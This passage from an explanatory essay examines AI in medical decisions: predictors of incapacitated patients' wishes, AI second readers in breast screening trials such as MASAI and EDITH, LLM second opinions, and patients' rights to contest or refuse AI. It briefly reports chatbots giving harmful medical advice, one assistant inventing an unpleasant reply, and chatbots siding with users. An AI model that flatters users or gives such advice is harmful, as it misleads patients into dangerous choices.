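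Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Alice might have spent years telling her family that withdrawing life support is a sin, and only recently told a friend that she was having doubts. A model trained on all her messages would probably repeat the view she expressed most often. Giving more weight to private messages wouldn't help, because both views appear in private messages.

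Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would represent the meaning of Alice's messages as lists of numbers, and do the same for one statement in favour of life support and one against. It would then find the messages closest in meaning to each statement and show them word for word, with dates and links to the originals. Her relatives and doctors would decide what the messages meant.

A search tool would still influence their decision. Marchegiani's sample results list Alice's organ donor registration as evidence that she might not want life-sustaining treatment, but many donors want doctors to do everything possible to save them first. The tool could also miss an important message. Marchegiani acknowledges that because it shows Alice's exact words, it could reveal an affair or a friend's secrets to her family.

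The dilemma is weakest where the evidence is relevant but inconclusive. Alice may never have mentioned life support, but may have refused a risky operation, nursed a paralysed brother and written often about her independence. No single message answers the doctor's question, but together they might support a prediction. Researchers could test whether a model would draw a better conclusion from them than her sister would. Marchegiani accepts that accuracy is an empirical question, but wants developers to compare the predictor with the search tool as well as with relatives. She thinks the predictor would have to be significantly more accurate to make up for the lost transparency.

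### Replies from the predictor's designers

Earp and colleagues had answered similar objections from other critics before Marchegiani's paper appeared. Their main reply is that a predictor should be compared with current practice, in which relatives also rely on partial memories and can confuse the patient's wishes with their own. A predictor no more accurate than relatives might still help by giving them another source of information, or by drawing on messages from the weeks when they had lost touch with the patient.

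The case for a predictor is strongest for patients who have no relatives or close friends. Without a predictor, a doctor who has never spoken to such a patient may have no personal information on which to base a decision. Marchegiani's search tool would also help, though a stranger might take seriously a remark that a sister would recognise as a joke.

Earp and colleagues also suggest that an LLM could give reasons for its prediction. In their example, it cites an email in which a man named John said he would never want to live in the state a friend's father was in after a stroke. But as Marchegiani points out, John's family can read the email themselves if it exists. A reason based on an invented email would be worse than no reason, and someone would have to find the original to check that it was real.

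Earp and colleagues are optimistic about accuracy partly because of a study in which LLMs received transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and then answered a social survey on their behalf. The models matched people's answers about 85% as often as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most relatives achieve, but relatives' accuracy is the share of answers they predict correctly, with no adjustment for how consistently people answer. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the models would have matched 68% of them (0.85 × 0.80). Marchegiani adds that these models were given the transcripts to consult, whereas a fine-tuned predictor could not consult the patient's messages.

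Relatives may welcome help from a preference predictor. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of using one. The other five would not use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. The interviewees generally wanted to control how a prediction affected the decision, and some feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

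Earp and colleagues want the predictor to be optional and people to remain responsible for the decision. The Bioethics Today editorial *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* questions whether this would be enough. Courts have given priority to what the patient would have chosen, so doctors may feel bound by a number presented as that choice. Earp and colleagues propose small, controlled trials to measure whether people feel pressure to defer to the predictor.

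### Helping people to decide in advance

Funer and Hempeler think more of the effort should go into advance care planning, though they don't oppose predictors. In advance care planning, people discuss their goals and values with health professionals and work out what care they would want in future, which they can record in a directive.

Two reasons have been given for preferring a patient's stated wish to a predicted one. The stated wish is better evidence, because the patient actually formed and expressed it. It is also an act of choice, so on this view even a perfect prediction would lack the authority of an advance directive. Similarly, a man's signed will can give his niece his house, but an accurate prediction that he would have left it to her cannot.

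Earp and colleagues agree that an up-to-date directive that fits the situation would be ideal, but their practical objection is that health services have promoted care planning for decades with limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning influenced end-of-life treatment or made care more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler accept that the record is mixed but think better tools could improve it.

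A written directive also depends on someone following it. HealthDay's *Surrogates Less Likely to Recommend Life-Sustaining Treatment for Patients With Dementia* (2026) reports a survey in which 5,965 people read about seriously ill older patients and said what the patients' surrogates should choose. When a directive requested life-sustaining treatment, respondents recommended it for 66.3% of patients without dementia and 41.0% of those with dementia. Some may have thought patients with dementia would no longer want the treatment, while others may have applied their own view of life with the condition. Even with a directive or a prediction of the patient's wishes, the surrogate would still have to decide.

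AI can also help with planning. *PreCare* (2025) describes three AI assistants that help people explore their values, understand treatments and write a directive. Northeastern Global News' *This AI voice assistant could help critically ill patients in end-of-life care* reports a pilot in which an LLM-based assistant talked with 55 emergency patients about their wishes. Forty-nine completed the conversation and 46 found the system acceptable, but researchers had to stop one conversation after the assistant made up an unpleasant reply. The pilot did not show whether patients later got the care they wanted.

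The predictor trained on a person's answers to dilemmas competes most directly with advance directives, because someone who has an hour to answer its questions could spend that hour writing a directive. Marchegiani would prefer that they write the directive, or that doctors read the answers themselves. But a directive can't cover every situation, and a predictor might extend a person's answers to one they never considered. Other researchers have suggested combining the two by having a predictor fill in a draft directive for the person to correct while they still can.

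### Which uses would displace the patient

No hospital appears to use a preference predictor to make treatment decisions. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review from November 2024, found that such tools were not yet used in patients' medical decisions. Earp and colleagues had not finished testing their prototype by early 2026, and NUS Medicine describes its tool as a proof of concept. In September 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues still discussed predictors as a future possibility. Hospitals do use AI for related tasks. *The AI 'heat map' driving Mayo's palliative care expansion*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes Mayo Clinic software that flags patients who may need palliative care. The software doesn't predict what those patients would choose.

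The three questions from the start can therefore be applied only to proposals. Rid and Wendler suggested that a prediction could serve as an aid to discussion, a weak default that relatives could reject, or a strong default that would stand unless there was compelling reason to think it wrong. The same prediction would affect patients and relatives differently in each role.

| Proposed use | Effect on the patient's own report | Effect on the relatives' judgment |
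|---|---|---|
| The family reads the patient's messages and also sees a prediction | Adds | Adds |
| The family sees only a prediction based on the messages | Filters | Adds, if they can easily reject it |
| The prediction is a strong default | Filters, if it draws on the patient's words | Overrides, unless they have compelling evidence |
| The patient corrects and signs a draft directive | Carries it forward | Gives them a stated wish to follow |
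| Doctors use a prediction although the patient could answer | Replaces | Depends on whether doctors also consult them |

A prediction based on demographics includes nothing the patient said. If she left no messages or directive and has no friends who could report her wishes, the prediction displaces no report, but it might still replace a doctor's careful judgment about what would be best for her.

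The last row of the table shows the clearest case of displacement. Incapacity is often temporary. A man with delirium after an operation may be unable to discuss a feeding tube on Monday night but able to on Tuesday morning. If the decision can wait, a prediction on Monday would replace an answer he could have given himself.

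## AI as the second opinion

Breast screening offers the best evidence on whether software can replace a second person, because cancers that the readers miss usually cause symptoms or appear on a later scan. A preference predictor is harder to check, because nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether it got her wishes right.

### Why shared mistakes matter

A second reader can catch a mistake only by not making it too. Suppose two readers each miss a share *p* of cancers, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both readers miss exactly the same cancers. The share that both miss is then:

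*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two readers each miss 20% of cancers, they both miss the same 4% of cancers when their misses are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), but 12% when the correlation is 0.5. At that higher correlation, the second reader catches 8 of every 20 cancers the first one missed, instead of 16.

A less accurate second reader can therefore leave fewer cancers undetected. When the second reader misses a different share, *q*, the formula becomes *pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). A second reader who misses 30% of cancers, but whose misses correlate at only 0.1 with the first reader's, would leave about 8% undetected instead of 12%. A hospital that compared products by accuracy alone could easily choose one that leaves more cancers undetected.

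There is some evidence that software and radiologists miss different cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography system on 115,973 old scans from five NHS screening services. The system detected 25% of the interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after readers have cleared the woman's scan. If it had missed the same cancers as the readers, it would have detected none of these. But these were old scans, and in a clinic someone would have had to believe the software for its detections to make a difference.

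Showing radiologists the software's marks can make their mistakes more like the software's. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. If the readers and the software each missed 20% of cancers overall, those figures would correspond to a rise in the correlation between their misses (*r*) from about 0.1 to about 0.5. The readers seem to have treated unmarked areas as safe. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the effect in a clinic could be much weaker.

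A second reader may also respond differently to an AI's reading than to a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system reading first, on its own, had a sensitivity of 83.6%, close to the radiologists' average of 84.3%. But after a second radiologist made the final decision, sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI had read first and 90.7% when a radiologist had. The AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists, so second readers may have become too ready to dismiss its warnings. The cohort contained far more cancers than ordinary screening, and the readers would have recalled about 17% to 21% of women for more tests, so the gap may differ in size in a real programme.

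### The MASAI trial

MASAI was the first randomised trial to use AI in a national breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its investigators randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either standard double reading by two radiologists or screening with AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, January 2026). The software was Transpara 1.7.0, made by ScreenPoint Medical (Hall, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, 2026).

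The software gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, according to Live Science's *A second set of eyes*. The software could also highlight suspicious areas for the radiologists. About 90% of scans had only one reader, so the software replaced the second radiologist for most women in the AI group.

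| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group had 44% fewer scans to read. The investigators' main concern was whether this would cause more cancers to be missed, so their primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers. They had decided in advance to call the AI method non-inferior if the results ruled out a rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI method met this criterion.

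Passing that test does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so no difference is well within the range. The rates amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Live Science nevertheless reported that the AI method had reduced interval cancers. The trial does show that replacing most second readings with software probably did not make them much more common.

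The rise in sensitivity is better supported (*p* = 0.031). Sensitivity here means the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or in the interval afterwards. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light before the next screening round. Some might have appeared later and been harder to treat, so finding them early may have helped, but others might never have caused harm, and treating them would have been unnecessary.

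Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis. Two of the trial's results are mildly reassuring. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, where overdiagnosis is a particular worry. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or were stage T2 or higher (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues did not test these differences statistically.

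MASAI tested the risk score and the highlighted areas together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also can't show whether the highlights made radiologists miss cancers the software missed. If so, the software found more additional cancers than radiologists missed this way.

### Other programmes and the EDITH trial

ScreenTrustCAD kept the AI's opinion separate from the radiologists'. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists could not see the AI's results, and that any scan above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Using AI as a third reader found more cancers than conventional double reading. The trial also examined replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection was 1.04 times as high as with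 two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), so AI was again non-inferior to the second radiologist.

In South Korea, one radiologist normally reads each scan, so AI has no second reader to displace. The AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without. A review pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM but advises against using the combined figure because the three studies addressed different questions. Larger but non-randomised comparisons also found higher detection rates with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without in a German study of 463,094 women, and 8.2 with AI and 7.0 without in Denmark.

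Some researchers would let AI replace more than the second reader. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a study of 30,724 old Norwegian scans in which AI triage could have cut radiologists' reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Removing every second reading saves only half the work, so a 70% cut would leave many women with no human reader.

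The software also has to work on each clinic's scans. When the researchers ran Google's system on 9,266 new cases at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold for flagging cancer because the scans differed from the earlier ones. A wrongly set threshold would affect every scan at the site.

The UK began a much larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. Nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years at 30 sites, starting in Cambridge, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The trial uses four AI systems, so its results should depend less on one product than MASAI's do. Women receive information about the trial with their usual screening invitation and can opt out.

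Two specialists currently check each NHS mammogram, and EDITH will test whether one is enough for most of them when AI assists. Cancer Research UK's chief executive called the AI "a second pair of eyes", but the planned saving comes from having it replace one of the two specialists. NHS England says that a specialist will still see every scan and that NHS staff will make all the clinical decisions. EDITH also matters because England screens women only every three years, while MASAI counted interval cancers for up to two years after a woman's last screening. MASAI's results therefore don't show what happens to a missed cancer in the third year.

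The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* calls the start of recruitment to the EDITH trial positive, but warns that the software won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists to cut delays. If the NHS trained fewer radiologists because it expected the software to replace them, and EDITH then went badly, it would find it hard to go back to two readers.

### Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement

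EDITH and MASAI fix in advance how many people read a scan. Kempt and Nagel propose that the number should depend on whether the AI and the doctor agree. Under their "rule of disagreement", the doctor and an AI system each make a diagnosis. The doctor can proceed if the two agree, but another doctor must give a second opinion if they don't.

The rule follows from their view that doctors can settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons, which a diagnostic AI can't do. Two equally qualified doctors with the same evidence should give each other's conclusions equal weight. A doctor who learns that a colleague disagrees should therefore give a reason for going ahead anyway. A doctor who is contradicted by an AI should give a reason too, but may be unable to say what is wrong with the AI's conclusion.

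Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a respected colleague who disagrees with a doctor's diagnosis and dies before explaining why. The doctor shouldn't simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer answer for it. The sensible response is to ask somebody else. If the colleague agreed with the doctor before dying, Kempt and Nagel see nothing left to discuss.

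The rule is weakest when the radiologist and the AI agree. Suppose a small cancer slightly distorts dense tissue on a mammogram, and the radiologist clears the scan. The AI clears it too, because few of the radiologist-labelled scans it learned from showed this kind of distortion. The rule tells the radiologist to proceed, so the woman goes home and nothing prompts anyone to look again. In ordinary double reading, a second radiologist would at least have had a chance to see the distortion.

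The formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the radiologist and the AI each miss 200 of 1,000 cancers.

| What happens to 1,000 cancers | Unrelated misses (*r* = 0) | Correlated misses (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the cancer | 640 | 720 |
| They disagree, so a second doctor decides | 320 | 160 |
| Both miss it and the woman goes home | 40 | 120 |

When the radiologist and the AI make more similar mistakes, they disagree half as often, and three times as many cancers get past both of them. A manager who saw fewer disagreements might conclude that the system was working well, because it would take up less of the doctors' time. To count the cancers both missed, somebody would have to recheck cases where they had agreed.

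*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated double reading on 275,900 mammogram cases, with AI as one of the two independent readers and a person to settle disagreements. The share of cases that needed settling rose from 3.3% with two human readers to 12.3% with AI. The overall human workload still fell by 30% to 45% because AI did the second reading, and cancer detection was at least non-inferior.

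The rule also assumes that the doctor reaches a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. If the doctor sees the AI's answer first and is swayed by it, the two will agree more often without either being more likely to be right. The order may matter less for some tasks, though. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first or the second opinion.

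Supporters of AI have the opposite objection, that the rule gives people too much power. Google's system detected interval cancers in women whom the original readers had cleared. Under the rule, the AI's warning would have gone to a second doctor, who might have dismissed it for the same reason as the first. If the AI is more accurate than either doctor, letting two doctors outvote it could worsen care. Kempt and Nagel reply that a good overall record doesn't settle a particular disagreement, and that someone has to be able to answer for the result. But a patient might reasonably care more about having her cancer found than about who is accountable if it is missed.

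Outside screening, it is often unclear what counts as disagreement. A mammogram reader either recalls a woman or doesn't, but a diagnostic chatbot such as AMIE may list seven possible diagnoses, with the doctor's choice third. Kempt and Nagel require a second human when the AI "contradicts" the doctor, so a clinic would have to decide whether third place is a contradiction. A loose definition of agreement would make contradictions rare and the rule nearly useless, while a strict one might take up most of the second doctors' time.

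### When a second AI counts as independent

Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that patients have a moral right, separate from whatever the law now provides, to a second opinion on a diagnosis that an AI system helped to make. Kempt and Nagel would have a person check the AI, but Ploug and Holm argue that an independent AI system could satisfy this right.

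They base the right partly on how AI makes mistakes. When a patient asks a doctor to reconsider, the doctor may notice something new. A fixed AI model generally gives the same output for the same data, so asking again achieves nothing. LLM chatbots are a partial exception because their answers can vary between conversations. But an answer that changes by chance is no more independent than the first, and a patient who keeps asking may stop when she gets an answer she likes.

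Ploug and Holm do not insist on a human second opinion, because it takes doctors' time and because doctors may become less independent if they come to rely on AI and lose skill. Where every hospital in a region uses the same software, an AI system built differently might be a better check than another doctor. Ploug and Holm also accept that patients may trust a doctor more, and suggest letting them choose between a doctor and an AI system while evidence accumulates. They expect it may eventually make sense to offer only an AI second opinion.

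The argument depends on what "independent" means, which Ploug and Holm leave open. Systems from different companies are not necessarily independent, because they can share mistakes if they learned from the same scans or if the same kind of expert labelled the scans. Many LLMs learn from much of the same public text, so a misconception that is common in that text could turn up in all of them. The same answer from three chatbots may therefore amount to little more than one opinion.

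Training data is only one source of shared mistakes. If an ambient scribe leaves out a patient's remark about her new tablets, every system that reads the note will miss it, even if the systems were built very differently. A second opinion based on the same file also depends on what the first doctor chose to record. An AI or a doctor could recover the missing remark by interviewing the patient again.

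A hospital would do better to measure how often two systems make the same mistakes than to infer it from whether they share training data, which doesn't prove it either way. It could run both systems on past cases where the diagnosis later became clear, and count how many both got wrong. If each missed 20 of 100 cancers, and 14 of those were the same, the correlation between their misses would be (0.14 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or about 0.6. The second system would then catch only 6 of the first one's 20 misses. The hospital would need many more than 100 cancers for a reliable estimate. It should also repeat the count for different groups of patients, because two systems might make different mistakes on most women but the same ones on women whose scans were rare in both sets of training data.

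### One model in several roles

*AI Consilium* (October 2026), a benchmark by Bokov and colleagues, tested second opinions written by eight LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several Qwen models. The main test used 190 difficult cases with known diagnoses from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, a model chose up to five specialist roles, such as neurologist and radiologist, and wrote a separate opinion in each. It then combined these opinions into one report, which all the roles reviewed and voted on for up to five rounds. Each model wrote its reports both as free text and in a structured format.

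Another LLM, GPT-OSS-120B, scored the 3,040 final reports from 0 to 3 on eight criteria. The researchers had adjusted its instructions so that its scores would match six doctors' ratings of other cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging 2.77 for its structured reports, and Qwen3-Next-80B did worst with 2.20. The models were much better at some parts of a second opinion than others. The table shows the scores for five of the eight criteria and how far the LLM judge's scores typically were from the doctors'.

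| Part of the second opinion | Average score, structured reports (0 to 3) | Average gap between judge and doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent reasoning | 2.82 | 0.89 |
| List of possible diagnoses | 2.77 | 0.56 |
| Plan for tests and treatment | 2.74 | 0.50 |
| Safety | 2.13 | 1.07 |
| Final clinical conclusion | 1.38 | 1.67 |

On these scores, the models reasoned fluently and listed sensible possibilities but often failed to reach a sound conclusion. That would be a serious weakness in a second opinion, because a patient deciding whether to have an operation needs more than a list of possibilities. But the judge was least reliable on the final conclusion, where its scores differed from the doctors' by more than half the scale on average, so the low score may reflect the judge's errors as much as the quality of the reports. The lower score for safety, which covers things like contraindications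 and monitoring, is somewhat better supported, though the judge's safety scores were also often a point away from the doctors'.

A unanimous vote among the AI roles is weaker evidence than agreement among five specialists who trained separately, because the roles aren't independent. The "neurologist" and the "radiologist" were the same model with different instructions, and Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that such roles may share mistakes. All the roles approved the report in the first round in 39.6% of cases, and eventually in 97.8%. Yet reports that took two rounds scored slightly lower (2.42) than those that took one (2.53), perhaps because the models needed more rounds when their first reports were weaker.

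The final reports scored higher than the main specialist role's opinion on every shared criterion, so combining the roles probably helped, perhaps because the model had more chances to revise its work. The models might have seen some of the published cases in training, and no doctor or patient used the opinions. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing models than for showing whether a second opinion from any of them would improve care.

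### Patients who check their doctors

Patients can get a second opinion from AI without waiting for a hospital to offer one. OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people consult ChatGPT for wellness advice every week, according to KIOS's *ChatGPT saved my life*, a 2026 NPR report. That figure includes people asking about diet and sleep, so it doesn't show how many use the chatbot to check what a doctor has told them.

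In the same report, Bethany Crystal describes waking from a nap with red spots all over her legs. ChatGPT told her she needed immediate evaluation because she might be at risk of bleeding. Doctors eventually diagnosed immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare autoimmune disorder that can lower the number of platelets, which help blood clot. She thinks she might not have reached the emergency department in time if the chatbot's advice had been less insistent.

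A 60-year-old man developed paranoia and hallucinations after he asked ChatGPT how to cut down on salt and then took sodium bromide, which is toxic when it builds up in the body. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco told NPR that an AI had suggested ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, to a patient with testicular cancer. He mainly feared that such a patient would go without treatment for a curable cancer.

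The stories of Crystal and the man who took bromide are about first opinions, because neither was checking a doctor's advice. Joe Riley's is a clearer example of a second opinion going wrong. He refused leukaemia treatment after a chatbot convinced him that the treatment would harm him. Such cases show what can happen but not how often. Reporters are unlikely to hear from people who got good advice and recovered, who have little reason to contact them, and cannot hear from those who died after bad advice.

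Burt Rosen, who has two kinds of cancer, uses AI mostly to understand his doctors. It explains his test results in plain English before appointments, so he and his oncologist can use the visits to plan what to do. This adds to the doctor's opinion without competing with it. Patients interviewed for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* described something similar, and most said AI had maintained or strengthened their trust in doctors. One had suspected a virus was causing their stomach pain. The AI and the doctor both attributed the pain to recent meals, and the patient then found the doctor's diagnosis easier to accept.

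A chatbot's agreement with a doctor is reassuring only if the chatbot reached its view separately. A patient who types "my doctor says it's my diet, is that right?" has given the chatbot the doctor's answer before it has assessed the symptoms. If she types that she is sure the doctor is wrong, a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may support her. A patient who wants an independent check would do better to describe the symptoms and test results first and mention the doctor's diagnosis afterwards.

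Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment, led by a team at the university and published in 2026, that tested what happens to trust when the AI disagrees with the doctor. In the experiment, 135 US adults had a short online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot. CareBot either agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

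When CareBot agreed, participants found the recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they thought the medical question was more uncertain and the doctor lazier. These effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex humanlike. The increase in uncertainty was larger for those who already believed that machines are more accurate and objective than people.

Dr. Alex was itself a chatbot, because it wasn't practical to give every participant the same experience with human doctors. The result may therefore not apply to a doctor the patient has known for years, or to a decision about cancer. Losing some trust in a doctor may also make a patient safer if the doctor is wrong. The experiment measured how disagreement changed participants' impressions, but not whether it led them to better decisions.

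### What else a second doctor provides

Catching mistakes is the part of a second opinion that AI can most clearly provide. In screening, it already catches them about as well as a second radiologist, and perhaps better. That is most of the second reader's job on a mammogram, because the reader normally never meets the woman. A patient who asks another doctor about an operation usually wants more than a check for mistakes.

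A patient seeking a second opinion may want somebody to hear her story afresh. A second doctor can ask about the pain from the beginning and learn something that the first one never wrote down. A chatbot can also take a new history, as AMIE did in Boston, but people disagree about whether the patient has then been heard. *Exploring Primary Care Patients' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* found that patients' trust in doctors rests partly on an emotional connection, and that many felt supported by their doctor's body language. A patient who felt dismissed by the first doctor may not feel any better for typing the same story to a chatbot, though another may prefer to do so because she finds doctors intimidating.

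LLMs now explain their opinions at length, but a convincing explanation may not be sound. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people in which an AI dermatology tool explained its conclusions in plain language. Persuasive explanations made people without medical training more likely to trust the tool whether it was right or wrong, and the effect was much weaker among those with clinical training. The patients who most need a second opinion explained to them are therefore probably the least able to judge the explanation. Doctors can also be persuasive and wrong, but a second doctor can question the first doctor's reasons and sometimes change that doctor's mind.

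Ploug and Holm add that explaining a diagnosis to a patient is a moral act as well as a technical one. A good doctor judges what a frightened patient can take in that day, what she wants to know and what she needs to know to choose. Ploug and Holm expect AI to surpass doctors at diagnosis in some fields long before it can make these judgments. They still think patients should be free to choose an accurate diagnosis that no doctor can fully explain, and a patient with a treatable cancer might well agree.

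Responsibility is the hardest part of a second opinion to hand over to software. Kempt and Nagel say that doctors who work on a diagnosis together share moral responsibility for it. When the second reader is a program, the doctor carries that responsibility alone. Patients seem to care about this. The primary care review found that patients trust doctors partly because doctors have a reputation to lose. *Development of the perceived AI–physician consistency and trust scale for cardiology* cites a philosophical argument that people may be able to rely on AI but not trust it, because it has neither goodwill nor moral responsibility.

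A second surgeon who tells a patient that she doesn't need the operation accepts some of the blame if that turns out to be wrong, which gives the surgeon a reason to examine her properly first. A company can also be liable for its software, and a patient harmed by a missed cancer may care more about compensation than about anyone's conscience, but compensation comes after the harm.

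## Patients' rights to explanation, refusal and review

Contestability is a patient's practical ability to question an AI-supported decision and have it reconsidered. Compensation can't undo a missed cancer, so someone needs to review the decision while it can still be changed.

*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* distinguishes information from agency, and consent from contestability. An explanation can show a patient how a decision was made, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider it. Consent is given beforehand, and a patient who agreed to let software read her scan may still think it read the scan wrongly. A formal appeal is one way to contest a decision, but asking the doctor to look again can also work and is often quicker.

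### What a patient should be able to question

European privacy law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, but does not specify how much. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, propose that patients should get enough information to contest the decision. This requires far less than retracing every calculation, which nobody could do for a large neural network, so they argue that hospitals could comply without switching to simpler, less accurate software.

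Their list has 13 pieces of information under four headings: the data used, possible bias, the system's performance, and the division of labour between AI and staff. An invented case shows what a patient could learn from each. Daniel, a 58-year-old wheelchair user, has been coughing for ten weeks. His GP sends him for a chest X-ray, software reads it as clear, and he gets a letter saying the result is normal.

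| What Daniel could question | Information he would need | What he might discover |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The types of data used and where they came from | The software saw only the image, not the GP's note that he had coughed up blood |
| Bias | What the system learned from, who labelled it and how anyone tested for bias | Nearly all the X-rays it learned from showed people standing, and he was sitting |
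| Performance | How accurate it is, how anyone tested that, which findings mattered most, the alternatives, and what would prompt a new decision | It misses 10 of every 100 lung cancers |
| Division of labour | What the AI did, what staff did and who is responsible | Radiologists at this hospital open only the X-rays that the software flags |

Each discovery gives him something different to ask for. He could ask a doctor to take the blood into account, perhaps by ordering a more detailed scan, or ask a radiologist to read the X-ray. If he has plausible grounds to suspect bias, Ploug and Holm would also entitle him to an investigation of his own case. The hospital might test whether the software misses known cancers more often in people X-rayed sitting down.

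The performance figure is harder to use. Suppose the software also clears 80 of every 100 people who don't have cancer. If 10 in 1,000 people have cancer, it clears 793, one of whom has cancer. But if 100 in 1,000 people with symptoms like Daniel's have cancer, it clears 730, and 10 of them, or 1 in 73, have cancer. The same software is then about 11 times as likely to be wrong when it clears someone like him. Ploug and Holm recognise that accuracy figures alone give a patient little basis for an argument, so they add the key findings, the alternatives and the conditions for reconsidering.

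Few patients could judge a training set, and Ploug and Holm expect most won't want to contest anything. Under their proposal, doctors would only have to tell every patient that AI advice played a part. Hospitals and developers would keep other information available, and staff would learn to explain it.

Some of the information patients need to contest an AI diagnosis may be hard to get. A hospital that uses a commercial LLM may be unable to find out who labelled its training data, and identifying the findings that most influenced the diagnosis requires at least a partial explanation of an opaque system. Requiring contestability could therefore restrict the choice of software more than Ploug and Holm suggest. They accept that doctors can't fully reconstruct their own reasoning either, and they want patients to be able to contest doctors' diagnoses too, using a different list of information.

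### Refusing AI

Some patients would rather keep AI out of their care. Focus group participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to opt out and to correct the AI if it was wrong. Health professionals in *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* saw no need for consent when AI only helps a clinician who makes the decision.

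Ploug and Holm have defended a patient's right to have doctors alone make the diagnosis and treatment plan, even if the doctors use equipment that contains AI. They base this right mainly on citizenship, arguing that people who worry about the role of AI in society can act on that concern by refusing it in their own care, as long as the concern is rational and meets the standards of public debate. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) supports the right but objects that this basis would require someone to judge each patient's ideology or religion. The paper bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead. It would also limit the right where refusal would oblige a doctor to cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment, where the cost is too high, or where other patients would lose adequate care.

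A serious objection to letting patients refuse AI is the effect on other patients. Refusing AI usually takes up more staff time, whereas refusing surgery frees a surgeon's time. The extra time may be small if few people refuse. In MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, AI-supported screening took about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. If 10 of every 100 women refused AI and had two human readers, radiologists would do about 119 readings instead of 110, an increase of 8%. The extra time would be much greater if a hospital had to keep a whole team in practice for a handful of patients.

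Patients who refuse an AI that is more accurate than their doctor may get worse care, but that alone doesn't remove their right to refuse, since adults can refuse treatment that would help them. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* explains that UK patients can refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. It is less clear whether they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their tissue, because professionals generally decide how to process samples.

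Many respondents to the survey in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* would let patients refuse AI even when refusing seemed unwise. One asked what would happen if it became normal for AI to read scans and people lost the skill. Patients would then still have the right to refuse, but nobody could read their scans without AI.

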